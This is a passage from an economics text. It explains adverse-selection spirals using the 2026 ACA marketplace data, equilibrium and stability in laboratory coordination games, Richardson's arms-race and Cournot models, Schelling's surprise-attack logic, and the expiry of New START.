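The agency that insured Massachusetts state employees faced the same problem as Harvard but kept its generous plan. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, credit its policies of paying a fixed proportion of each premium, as Harvard did before 1995, and managing the generous plan very tightly.

A subsidy can go further and cover all of any price increase. If the government in the three-group example promised that nobody would pay more than 200 dollars, a higher price would give the healthy no reason to leave, and so the price would not rise. Like deposit insurance, this promise costs nothing extra as long as everybody stays. If people leave for some other reason, the government pays the extra cost of the sicker pool.

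A fine for being uninsured raises what people will pay for insurance, and a fine set as a percentage of the price can revive a pool when a fixed fine does not. Suppose the three-group pool is stuck at 300 dollars with the subsidy restored. A fixed fine of 32 dollars raises the middle group's limit to only 292, so nobody joins. A fine of 16% of the price starts at 48 dollars, and the middle group joins. The price then falls to 250 and the fine to 40, which is just enough to bring back the healthy group. The price settles at 200 and the fine at 32, which nobody pays because everyone is insured.

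Scheuer and Smetters recommend tying the Affordable Care Act's fine for being uninsured to premiums, as Massachusetts had earlier done with its own fine. In 2014 the federal fine was 95 dollars or 1% of income, whichever was greater. Congress reduced it to zero from 2019. In *Could a Website Really Have Doomed the Health Exchanges?* (2014), an earlier version of their paper, they also suggested letting insurers change prices more quickly, so that a failed experiment would cost them less.

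Risk adjustment pays insurers more for members who are likely to be ill. Harvard could have contributed more to the generous plan to cover its members' poorer health, so that employees paid only for the extra services, an approach Cutler and Reber favour. Risk adjustment works well when people choose between plans. But when healthy people leave insurance altogether, moving money between insurers doesn't bring them back, and the money has to come from outside the pool.

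Insurers could avoid adverse selection entirely by charging each group its own cost, 100, 200 or 300 dollars. But then anyone who fell ill would face a higher price, and people want insurance against that too. Regulators face this trade-off when they decide how far prices may vary with health, and Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) study it in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*.

### The American marketplaces in 2026

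Marketplace insurers may not charge people more for being ill, and since 2019 there has been no federal fine for going without insurance, so the marketplaces rely heavily on subsidies to keep healthy people enrolled. Tax credits limit what most buyers pay. During the pandemic Congress made the credits larger and extended them to people with incomes above four times the poverty level. It capped those people's payments at 8.5% of income. These enhanced credits expired on 31 December 2025.

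Forecasters expected healthy people to leave first. The American Academy of Actuaries warned in *Health Insurance Marketplace Stability Considerations for States* (2025) that healthy people respond more to price, and that their departure would raise costs and premiums again. McBride's *ACA (Obamacare) marketplace effectuated enrollment shows steep drop* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected almost 4 million people to drop their plans in 2026.

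Sign-ups fell by only about 5%, which at first made this look too gloomy, but many people who signed up, or whom the marketplace re-enrolled automatically, never paid. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) that 19.2 million people had paid-up plans in February 2026, down from a high of 22.1 million in 2025. The wider individual market, which includes plans sold outside the marketplaces, shrank from 25.2 million people in June 2025 to 20.5 million a year later (KFF, 2026, *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026*). This was the steepest annual decline since 2015 (Niasse, 2026, *US individual health insurance enrollment fell to 20.5 million people*).

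The consulting firm Wakely collects data from insurers covering nearly 80% of this market. The table compares the earlier forecasts and Wakely's April 2026 forecast, from *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?* by Anderson, Chin and Cohen, with the results. Most of the results come from KFF and Wakely's *Emerging 2026 ACA Data*.

| | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving the marketplaces | Almost 4 million | 2.6 million fewer in February 2026 than a year earlier |
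| Members of the individual market | 17% to 26% fewer over the year | 12% fewer in January to April, 18% fewer in June |
| Average payment after credits | 114% more for the same plan | 58% more |
| Health of members | Expected medical needs 2.9% to 6.5% higher | Risk score 6.3% higher in January to April |

Payments rose less than forecast because many people switched to cheaper plans. The average deductible, which patients pay before their insurance starts paying, rose by 37%, or more than 1,000 dollars. After the first four months, Wakely narrowed its estimate of the year's loss to between 19% and 23%, so the Congressional Budget Office's forecast may be too low.

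The remaining members seem to be sicker. If departures alone caused the 6.3% rise in risk scores, those who left would have cost about half as much as the average member. But risk scores also rise when members who stay fall ill or when doctors record more diagnoses, and Wakely's scores were already elevated in 2025. States that lost more members generally, but not always, saw larger increases in risk (Becker's, in *ACA enrollees are 6.3% sicker as marketplace shrinks*).

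The Trump administration attributes the fall in enrolment to its removal of fraudulent and improper sign-ups, which probably explains some of it. But if most of the missing 12% had been accounts that nobody used, the share of members with medical claims should have risen by about 14%, and it rose by 0.2%. The small rise also suggests that those who left were not mainly people who never see a doctor, although the claims data are still incomplete. The clearest evidence on the effect of the credits comes from New Mexico. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* reports that New Mexico was the only state to replace the lost credits in full with its own money, and the only one where enrolment did not fall.

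Premiums had already risen by 26% on average for 2026, according to CBS News' *Eroding ACA enrollment portends higher insurance rates*. Insurers set them before anyone had left but, unlike the insurer in the three-group example, were trying to anticipate who would leave. Wakely now advises them to check the assumptions they made about members' health. The benchmark premium, which the government uses to calculate the credits, is rising by another 13% for 2027, and 11 insurers plan to leave at least one state, according to EconoTimes' *ACA Benchmark Premiums Rise 13% as 2027 Enrollment Opens* (2026). Some of the increase reflects rising medical costs, which would have pushed up premiums anyway.

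This is the start of a spiral, but the ordinary tax credits, which did not expire, make a full collapse unlikely. They grow with the benchmark premium, so they absorb most of any increase. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS: This year's open enrollment brought fewer signups, higher premiums*, 87% of buyers still receive them and pay an average of 96 dollars a month, up from 74. The other 13% pay roughly 730 dollars a month by the same figures, and they pay the full amount of any increase, as do people who buy outside the marketplaces. The healthy people in these two groups are the most likely to leave next.

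The credits should also make the loss easier to reverse than in the three-group example, where the subsidy was a fixed sum. If Congress restored the enhanced credits, most buyers' payments would fall at once, however high premiums had become, and the government would pay the difference until healthier people returned. Insurers that had left a state might take longer to come back. Sign-ups for 2027 began in November under stricter eligibility rules (AP, *Obamacare sign-ups open with new eligibility rules, higher rates*, 2026), so it will be harder to tell how much of any further decline is due to price.

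## Laboratory games in which a changed payoff reverses behaviour

The 15-dollar subsidy cut damaged the insurance pool by removing an equilibrium. In some laboratory games, a change in payoffs reverses people's behaviour without changing any equilibrium. The economist Kaushik Basu published one of the best-known examples, the traveler's dilemma, in 1994.

An airline loses identical antiques belonging to two travellers. It asks each traveller, separately, to claim an amount between 180 and 300. It pays both of them the lower claim, then takes a further sum R from the one who claimed more and gives it to the one who claimed less.

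If both claim 300, both get 300. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 300 does better by claiming 299, which brings in 299 + R, as long as R is more than 1. If the other claims less than 300, then 300 is not the best reply either, so a sensible traveller never claims it. Once both have ruled out 300, the same reasoning rules out 299, and so on for 120 steps. At 180 there is no lower claim to make, and anyone who claims more loses R. Both claiming 180 is therefore the only Nash equilibrium for any R above 1. (If R is below 1, undercutting doesn't pay, and any claim is an equilibrium when both travellers make it.)

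| Your claim | The other's claim | You get at R = 5 | You get at R = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 299 | 300 | 304 | 479 |
| 300 | 299 | 294 | 119 |
| 300 | 180 | 175 | 0 |
| 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

A traveller who claims 300 and is undercut by 1 ends up 6 worse off than if both had claimed 300 when the penalty R is 5, and 181 worse off when R is 180. The equilibrium is the same for both values of R.

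### Claims under a small and a large penalty

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 University of Virginia students play the game for cents, once with R at 5 and once with R at 180, with other games in between. With R at 180, nearly 80% made claims near the minimum, and the average claim was 201. With R at 5, roughly the same proportion made claims near the maximum, and the average was 280. The order of the two versions alternated between sessions, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

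The students who claimed 300 at R = 5 made a reasonable choice. Suppose that 80% of opponents claim 300 and the rest claim 200, which gives the average of 280. A claim of 300 then earns 279 on average, and the best claim, 299, earns 282. The equilibrium claim of 180 always earns 185, about a third less than the best claim. At R = 180, if 80% of opponents claim 180 and the rest claim 285, a claim of 180 earns 216 on average and a claim of 300 earns 21.

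A traveller with no idea what the other will do could treat every claim as equally likely. If she raises her own claim from x to x + 1, she gains 1 against each of the 300 − x higher claims. She also loses R against a claim of x, which she no longer matches, and R against a claim of x + 1, which she no longer undercuts. She therefore gains by going higher as long as 300 − x is more than 2R, so her best claim is about 300 − 2R. This is 290 when R is 5 and falls to the minimum of 180 when R is 60.

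Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt tested six values of R in 1999, letting players claim between 80 and 200 cents. A different group of players faced each value and met random partners over several rounds. Goeree and Holt report the average claims in the last three rounds.

| R | Best claim against a random opponent | Average claim | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 195 | 80 |
| 10 | 180 | 186 | 80 |
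| 20 | 160 | 119 | 80 |
| 25 | 150 | 138 | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

The theoretical critical value of R is 1, but claims fell most between R = 10 and R = 20. The averages for R = 20 and R = 25 are in the wrong order, which suggests that groups differed a good deal. The random-opponent rule is accurate at both ends of the table and inaccurate in the middle, perhaps because players who met repeatedly had time to start undercutting one another. At R = 5, players moved away from the equilibrium as they gained experience, with the average claim rising from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth.

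An experiment in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) found that people vary in how many steps of undercutting they think through. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two players' values of R separately. Changing only a player's own R affected that player's claims as much as changing both values together. Raising only the opponent's R still lowered claims when the player's own R was low.

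The good outcome was never an equilibrium for the travellers, but they mostly reached it when the penalty was small. The fish farmers could not expect the same, because an owner who stopped filtering gained 299 dollars a month whatever the others did. By contrast, a traveller who undercuts at R = 5 gains 4 cents in 300, and only if she guesses the other's claim exactly.

### Pay that depends on the lowest effort

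The minimum-effort game has many equilibria instead of one. It resembles an assembly line on which the slowest worker sets the pace. Each of n players chooses an effort, earns 1 for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, and pays a cost c for every unit of their own:

pay = lowest effort − c × own effort.

Suppose everyone chooses an effort of 5 and c is between 0 and 1. A player who drops to 4 saves c but loses 1, and a player who rises to 6 pays c and gains nothing. The same holds at any other level, so any common effort is a Nash equilibrium and is stable against a deviation by one player. Each player earns 1 − c per unit of common effort, so everyone prefers the highest level. Changing c within this range does not add or remove any equilibria.

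To predict which equilibrium a group will reach, economists use a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own pay whenever that player alone changes their choice. For this game it is

P = lowest effort − c × (sum of all efforts).

If one player changes effort, the other players' costs stay the same, so P and that player's pay change by the same amount. Players who act one at a time to raise their own pay therefore always move the group uphill on P. When everyone chooses the same effort e,

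P = e − nce = e(1 − nc).

When all n players choose the same effort e, P rises with e if c is below 1/n and falls with e if c is above it. Every common effort is a local peak of P, where a group can stay. But if players sometimes make mistakes, the group moves off the lower peaks and tends to end up near the tallest one, which is at the highest effort when c is below 1/n and the lowest when c is above it. The group's total earnings, ne(1 − c), rise with effort in both cases. P differs from total earnings because it counts everybody's costs in full but the benefit of a higher minimum only once, since no single player takes the benefit to the others into account.

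The value 1/n also follows if a player choosing between high and low effort believes that the number of other players choosing high is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The probability that all of them choose high is then 1/n, and high effort has the higher expected payoff only if this probability is greater than c. The depositor on the borderline of a bank run had the same belief about how many others would withdraw.

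With two players and two choices, the potential implies the 50–50 belief of risk dominance, and high effort is selected if c is below one half. In such games the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. Here it differs from the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that is best for everybody, whenever c is above one half. With more players, the 50–50 belief is much more pessimistic than the belief the potential implies. If each of three colleagues independently chooses high with probability one half, all three do so one time in eight, compared with the one in four that the potential implies.

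### Large groups and pairs

The classic 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil bears on whether real groups split at the critical cost of 1/n. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7, paid 10 cents for each unit of their own effort and received 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum, so c was one half. This was far above the critical cost of about 0.07 for groups of 14 to 16 players. By the tenth round, 72% of players in the seven large groups were choosing the lowest effort, including at least one in every group. Brandts and Cooper (2004) summarise these results in *A Change Would Do You Good* and add that pairs almost always reached the highest effort.

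For pairs the critical cost is exactly one half, which makes P the same at every common effort, so the rule makes no prediction for them. Pairs probably succeeded because the same two people kept playing together. Effort was significantly higher in fixed pairs than when people changed partners, and a player with a fixed partner can choose a high effort for a round or two to encourage the other to do the same. In a group of 15, that player would have to persuade 14 people at once.

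Goeree and Holt kept the group at two players and raised the cost of effort instead. Effort fell dramatically, although the equilibria stayed the same. The potential predicts this fall when the cost rises from below one half to above it.

Imitation can also explain the collapse of large groups. Suppose 15 people choose 7 and one of them slips to 6. The minimum falls to 6, but the one who slipped paid for one unit less and now earns more than the other 14. Anyone who copies the best earner will also choose 6, although the slip left everyone, including the person who made it, worse off than before. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, showed that the outcomes closely match predictions based on the biologist John Maynard Smith's idea of evolutionary stability, which compares a newcomer's success with that of the existing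 population. The usual refinements of Nash equilibrium did not explain them.

### Mistakes that cost little

Potential and risk dominance pick one equilibrium from a list. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops the assumption that people always choose the best option. They choose better options more often, and err less often when errors cost more. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

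e^(λ × expected pay),

where λ measures how careful people are. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach perfect choice. Each player's expectations must also be correct, so they allow for other people's mistakes.

Take two players who choose between a low effort and one that is a unit higher. If p is the probability that a player chooses high, high effort earns p − c more than low effort on average, and so

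p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(p − c))).

If λ = 3, people pick an option worth one unit more than the alternative about 95% of the time, and the equation has one solution for each cost.

| Cost per unit of effort | Players choosing high effort |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 8% |

Behaviour flips at a cost of one half, as the potential predicts, but the change is steep and continuous instead of a jump. Mistakes reinforce each other, because a higher cost makes high effort slightly rarer, which lowers its payoff and makes it rarer still. If λ is above 4, meaning that people are more careful, the model can again have two stable solutions near a cost of one half, and it no longer determines which one a group will reach.

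The same logic explains the traveler's dilemma. If the other traveller claims 180 and R is 5, claiming 300 by mistake instead of 180 costs only 5 cents, so people will do it fairly often. Once some people claim 300, high claims become the better choice, and the others raise their claims too. When R is 180, the same mistake costs 180 cents. Goeree and Holt report that the distribution of claims over the last five rounds of the 1999 experiment was close to the prediction of a quantal response equilibrium.

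They also tested a game with nothing to coordinate on. The row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. Row gets 80 cents and column 40 if the choices are top-left or bottom-right, and the amounts are reversed otherwise. They then raised row's prize for top-left to 320 cents. In a Nash equilibrium each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between their two choices. Column's payoffs had not changed, so row should still have chosen top half the time. Instead, the share choosing top rose from 48% to 96%, and when the prize was 44 cents it was 8%. Column players came much closer to their predicted behaviour, choosing left 16% of the time when the prize was 320 cents, against a prediction of 12.5%, and 80% of the time when it was 44 cents, against a prediction of 91%. Row's reaction is in the direction that quantal response predicts, because a bigger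 prize for top-left makes choosing bottom a more expensive mistake.

### Firms that recovered when the bonus rose

Brandts and Cooper, whose study appeared in its final form in 2006, set the theory a harder test. They let groups fail first and then changed the payoffs. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, which the instructions called firms. Each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and received

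200 + (bonus × lowest hours in the firm) − (5 × own hours).

The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. If all four employees worked 40 hours, each earned 240, compared with 200 if nobody worked. But an employee who raised his hours from 0 to 10 lost 50 if the others stayed at 0, and gained only 10 if they all raised theirs too. To expect to break even, he had to be 94% sure that each of his three colleagues would do the same.

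| Bonus | Cost of effort as a share of the bonus | How sure he must be of each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 79% |
| 14 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 63% |

For four players the critical cost is 1/4, so the potential is highest at high effort only if the bonus is above 20. The firm keeps 60 minus four times the bonus for each hour of minimum effort, so at a bonus of 20 it would lose money on every hour. By this rule, no bonus the firm could afford would lead to high effort.

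By round 10, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee working zero hours, and nearly all of these had more than one. The researchers then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, 38 of which had someone at zero. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working 40 hours in 15 of those 38 firms, and only 11 still had someone at zero. In the ten firms whose bonus stayed at 6, average hours also rose slightly after the pause, but the increase faded within five rounds and the minimum never changed.

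A bigger bonus did not help more. All four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 stuck firms given a bonus of 14, and in 8 of the 14 given a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper couldn't explain why the largest bonus did worst, but guessed that people who already earned a lot saw less need to look for more. The number of employees who reacted strongly mattered more than the size of the bonus. In firms where one employee raised his hours by 20 or more at once, the lowest hours worked by any employee averaged 16 ten rounds later. Where all four did, the average was 30.

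Quantal response equilibrium does not explain these results. Fitted to the first ten rounds, it predicted a far smaller rise in effort than the one observed, and steadily larger rises for larger bonuses. It is also a static theory, so it does not account for a firm's history. A learning model that let some players look a round ahead did no better, because its simulated firms lost most of their gains in the next round. Simulated employees who had stayed at zero when the bonus rose chose 2.6 hours on average in the next round, while their real counterparts in the stuck firms chose 14.2 because they had seen their colleagues try and decided to join in.

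Brandts and Cooper conclude that raising the bonus worked mainly as a signal. Everyone got the increase at once and knew that the others had too, which gave them an occasion to act together. This fits the finding that a bonus of 8 worked as well as one of 14, and it suggests that raising incentives quietly, one employee at a time, would achieve much less.

### What happened when the bonus fell again

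A temporary charge could move the T game permanently to its good equilibrium, and a temporary change in incentives should be able to do the same here. At a bonus of 6, everyone working forty hours is still an equilibrium, since an employee who cuts 10 hours saves 50 and loses 60. But it is fragile, because working forty hours is worthwhile only if he is at least 94% sure that each colleague will do the same.

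In ten firms, the bonus rose from 6 to 14 and, after ten rounds, returned to 6. Two firms had never recovered, even at the higher bonus, and two others stayed at 40 hours throughout. In the remaining six, at least one employee cut his hours as soon as the bonus fell. Two of these six climbed back because the other employees kept their hours steady. In the other four, at least one colleague responded by cutting his own hours, and the cuts cascaded through the group of four, which settled at a lower level. The average minimum hours dropped sharply but stayed above their level in the first ten rounds, when the bonus had also been 6. In firms where the bonus fell from 14 to 10 instead, the average minimum rose.

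This hysteresis is useful, but four of eight recovered firms keeping their gains is modest evidence for recommending temporary bonuses. Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) gave stuck groups a temporary flat reward or penalty, and the groups tended to slide back once it ended. In the 1990 experiment, too, coordination collapsed quickly when players who had coordinated well in a closely related game moved to the minimum-effort game. How long a group has been stuck seems to matter less. When Brandts and Cooper waited 20 rounds before raising the bonus, the recovery was somewhat weaker, but the difference was statistically significant only in some of their tests.

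What the employees could see made a bigger difference. In these firms, everyone saw all four effort levels after each round. Brandts (2009) reports in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* that when players saw only the minimum, about as many groups failed at the start, but far fewer recovered. If only the minimum is shown and one colleague is still at zero, nobody else can see that an employee is working 40 hours to set an example. Talking also helped, as it did in the groups facing a danger line. Brandts reports that in a later experiment, where a player acted as manager and set the bonus, firms did better when the manager and employees had more ways to send each other messages.

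## Arms races and competing producers

Much of what happened in the laboratory firms after the bonus fell depended on how employees responded when a colleague worked fewer hours. The strength of such responses can by itself determine whether an equilibrium is stable. Two old models show how, one of countries arming against each other and one of firms selling the same product.

### Richardson's equations

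Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In his model, two countries hold arms x and y, which change at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

In Richardson's model, each country adds arms in response to its rival's stock (k and l are the reaction strengths), sheds them because they are a burden (a and b), and adds a constant amount because of its grievances (g and h). *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The levels at which both stocks stop changing are therefore a rest point. They are also a Nash equilibrium if governments want the levels that the equations lead them to.

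If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first wants k/a more, which makes the second want another (k/a) × (l/b). These successive increases shrink if the product of the two reaction strengths, kl, is less than the product of the two burdens, ab, and grow if it is greater. The arms levels are therefore stable only if ab exceeds kl.

Suppose the burden is 1 and the grievance 10 on each side, and both countries react equally strongly. They then settle at 10/(1 − k). The table follows them from a start with no arms. (In one unit of time, a country with no rival and no grievance would let its stock fall to 37%.)

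| Reaction strength | Level at which each settles | After 10 units of time | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 79 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 95 | 632 | 993 |
| 1.01 | none | 105 | 1,718 | 147,413 |

Raising the reaction strength from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both sides' equilibrium arsenals, and raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 removes the equilibrium. But after ten units of time, the arsenals in the races at 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only about 10%, so an observer could hardly tell which race will level off.

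Grievances affect the size of the arsenals but not their stability. If both countries' grievances halved, every number in the table would halve, but the arsenals in the last row would still grow without limit. A calm country can also restrain a nervous one. With reaction strengths of 2 and 0.4, the nervous country settles at 150 and the calm one at 70. If the calm country's reaction strength rises to 0.45, the levels roughly double to 300 and 145, and at 0.5 there is no equilibrium.

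This race has no hysteresis, so if the reaction strength falls from 1.01 back to 0.95, both countries come down to 200 however much they have built. This can change if military technology has increasing returns, meaning that each addition to a large force is worth more than the last. In work by Brito and Intriligator that Smith cites, there can then be several equilibria, and an arms control agreement might move two countries from a high one to a low one.

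### Firms that answer last year's output

The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described a similar rivalry in 1838. Several firms make the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. If a firm's rivals together produce Q, it maximizes its profit by producing (99 − Q)/2, so it cuts its own output by half a unit for each extra unit they produce.

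In 1960 the economist Theocharis studied the case where all firms follow this rule at once, each expecting its rivals to repeat last period's output. If n firms all start one unit above the equilibrium, each responds to its rivals' n − 1 extra units by producing (n − 1)/2 units below the equilibrium in the next period. The deviation therefore shrinks with two firms, stays the same size with three, and grows with four or more.

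| Period | Output of each of two firms | Of each of three | Of each of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 33.00 | 24.75 | 19.80 |
| 1 | 34.00 | 25.75 | 20.80 |
| 2 | 32.50 | 23.75 | 18.30 |
| 3 | 33.25 | 25.75 | 22.05 |
| 4 | 32.88 | 23.75 | 16.43 |
| 9 | 33.00 | 25.75 | 45.43 |
| 10 | 33.00 | 23.75 | 0 |
| 11 | 33.00 | 25.75 | 49.50 |

With two firms, output settles at the equilibrium. With three, it swings back and forth forever, and with four, the swings widen until, from the tenth period, the firms alternate between producing nothing and flooding the market. When they flood it, the price falls to zero and each firm loses 49.50, whereas it would earn 392 every period at the equilibrium. An error of one unit has wiped out the industry's profits. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when price falls in a straight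 line as total output rises, such firms always end up either at the equilibrium or in a two-period cycle like this one, even if their costs differ.

Puu (2008), in *On the Stability of Cournot Equilibrium when the Number of Competitors Increases*, notes that the economist Palander had published the same result 20 years before Theocharis. The result troubled economists because they expect a market with many sellers to approach perfect competition, but here a fourth seller makes the equilibrium unstable. Puu argues that a firm with constant costs has no natural size, so each added firm could become very large. When he gave each firm a capacity limit that shrank as the number of firms grew, the instability did not appear.

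### Slower and cleverer adjustment

As with the drivers on two roads, stability depends on how the firms adjust. The equilibrium is stable if each of the four firms moves less than 80% of the way to its best reply. With n firms the limit is 4/(n + 1). Rising costs can also make the equilibrium stable. With the price rule above and four firms, this happens if each extra unit costs over 1 more to make than the one before. If the firms take turns, they always reach the equilibrium, because each firm's move raises a potential function like that of the minimum-effort game. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors*, a 2015 paper, finds that when firms use different decision rules, extra competitors may make the equilibrium more stable.

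Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested the four-firm case with 48 students in Berlin, using the same price and cost as above. Each group of four played 40 rounds, with a calculator that could show a player the best reply to any output by the others. In half of the groups, each player had a one-in-three chance in every round of having to repeat their previous output, which should make the equilibrium stable.

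Output came nowhere near exploding in either kind of group. Over the last 20 rounds, total output averaged 84.0 in the groups predicted to be unstable and 82.6 in the others, compared with 79.2 at the equilibrium. Players moved all the way to the best reply only about 5% of the time. In the groups predicted to be unstable, they typically moved about 43% of the way towards the best reply and 32% of the way towards the average output of the others. Imitating the average does not change the total, so by these estimates, if a group's total output strayed from the equilibrium, it would overshoot on the way back by only about 7% of the original distance.

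The theory predicts behavior better where people have less room to smooth things out. Huck and colleagues describe a two-firm experiment by Cox and Walker in which play converged to the equilibrium when it was stable in theory and almost never stayed near it when it was unstable.

Slower adjustment would not stop the arms race in Richardson's model. It helps competing firms because a firm cuts output when its rivals raise theirs, and smaller steps keep it from overshooting. A country instead responds to a rival's buildup by adding more arms of its own. If both governments had a reaction strength of 1.01 and moved at half the speed, the race would take twice as long but end the same way.

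### Military budgets before 1914 and after

Richardson tested his model on the two alliances that went to war in 1914. *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), published after his death, contains the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary.

| Year | Combined budgets (million pounds) | Increase on the previous year | Excess over 194 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | | 5.2 |
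| 1910 | 204.8 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 10.1 | 20.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 23.8 | 44.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 50.3 | 95.0 |

Each increase is close to 73% of the amount by which average spending in the two years exceeded 194 million pounds, so the excess roughly doubled every year. In the model, this means that reaction outweighed burden by 0.73 and that the constant term was negative, a sign Richardson read as goodwill. An unstable race with some goodwill has a tipping point, which here is 194 million pounds. Taken literally, the model implies that the alliances were less than 3% above that point in 1909 and would have started to disarm if they had spent 6 million pounds less.

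The fit is very good, but it is a line with two adjustable constants through four points. Smith lists other processes that would produce the same growth, such as pressure from each country's own arms industry, or two countries responding to a third. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas called the idea of action and reaction highly dubious, because research on individual weapons had mostly traced them to domestic causes. Some governments did react by rule, though. Before the war, for example, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. Richardson himself noted that other wars had begun without an arms race.

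Later researchers estimated the equations from decades of data and mostly found little support for them. They had to decide whether to measure arms by spending, by spending as a share of national income or by number of weapons, which exchange rates to use, and how long a country takes to react. The results were sensitive to many of these choices. Smith warns that this freedom lets researchers keep searching for a version that confirms what they already believed. A 2007 survey by Smith and J. Paul Dunne found limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations.

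India and Pakistan are the best-studied pair, and their military spending seemed to follow a steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern broke down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. So even where researchers could estimate a reaction strength, it did not stay the same. Prediction would also need more precise estimates than such data allow, because the outcome in the worked example depends on the difference between 0.99 and 1.01.

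### The fear of being struck first

Richardson's equations do not model the decision to go to war, and Smith warns against confusing a stable arms race with a stable peace. The economist Thomas Schelling examined the stability of peace in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other may, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

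Suppose two hostile states each value peace at 10, and a state that strikes first gets F.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A state that waits gets | 10 | 0 |
| A state that strikes gets | F | 3 |

As long as F is below 10, each state prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both to wait. Suppose each government now believes there is a 5% chance that the other will strike regardless, through error or because a reckless leader takes over. Waiting then earns at most 9.50 on average. If F is 9.8, striking earns 9.46 on average and peace holds. If F is 9.9, striking earns 9.56, so both strike and each gets 3. The peaceful equilibrium disappears at an F of about 9.84, where both states still prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

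Schelling concluded that whether a state's weapons would survive an attack matters more than how many it has. If most of the rival's missiles are in submarines that nobody can find, a state gains little by striking first. At F = 6, peace would hold even if each government put the chance of an unprovoked strike at 50%.

People have long debated whether the outbreak of war in 1914 was a case of this. Stephen Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), argued that European leaders exaggerated the advantage of attacking first and therefore mobilised early and in secret. German planners counted on defeating France before Russia could bring up its whole army, so when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, they felt that each day of delay hurt their chances. Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

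Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the leaders had not lost control of events, because they understood that mobilisation meant war and ordered it anyway. The historian Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that German leaders wanted a war before Russia grew too strong. If so, Germany's F was above the value of peace, so peace was not an equilibrium and would have failed even without fear of a surprise attack.

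The two accounts can both be partly true, since less fear is enough to make a government strike if it expects to be weaker in a few years. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted only three wars between states since 1816 that began because one side feared an imminent attack. One was the First World War, but he found other motives in all three. Schelling's mechanism therefore seems rare, at least as a sufficient cause of war.

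### After New START

The New START treaty, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Much of the treaty stopped working in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, and the United States followed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, left the two countries without a treaty limit on such weapons for the first time since 1972.

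In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and that on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a better one. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. Russia's spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not.

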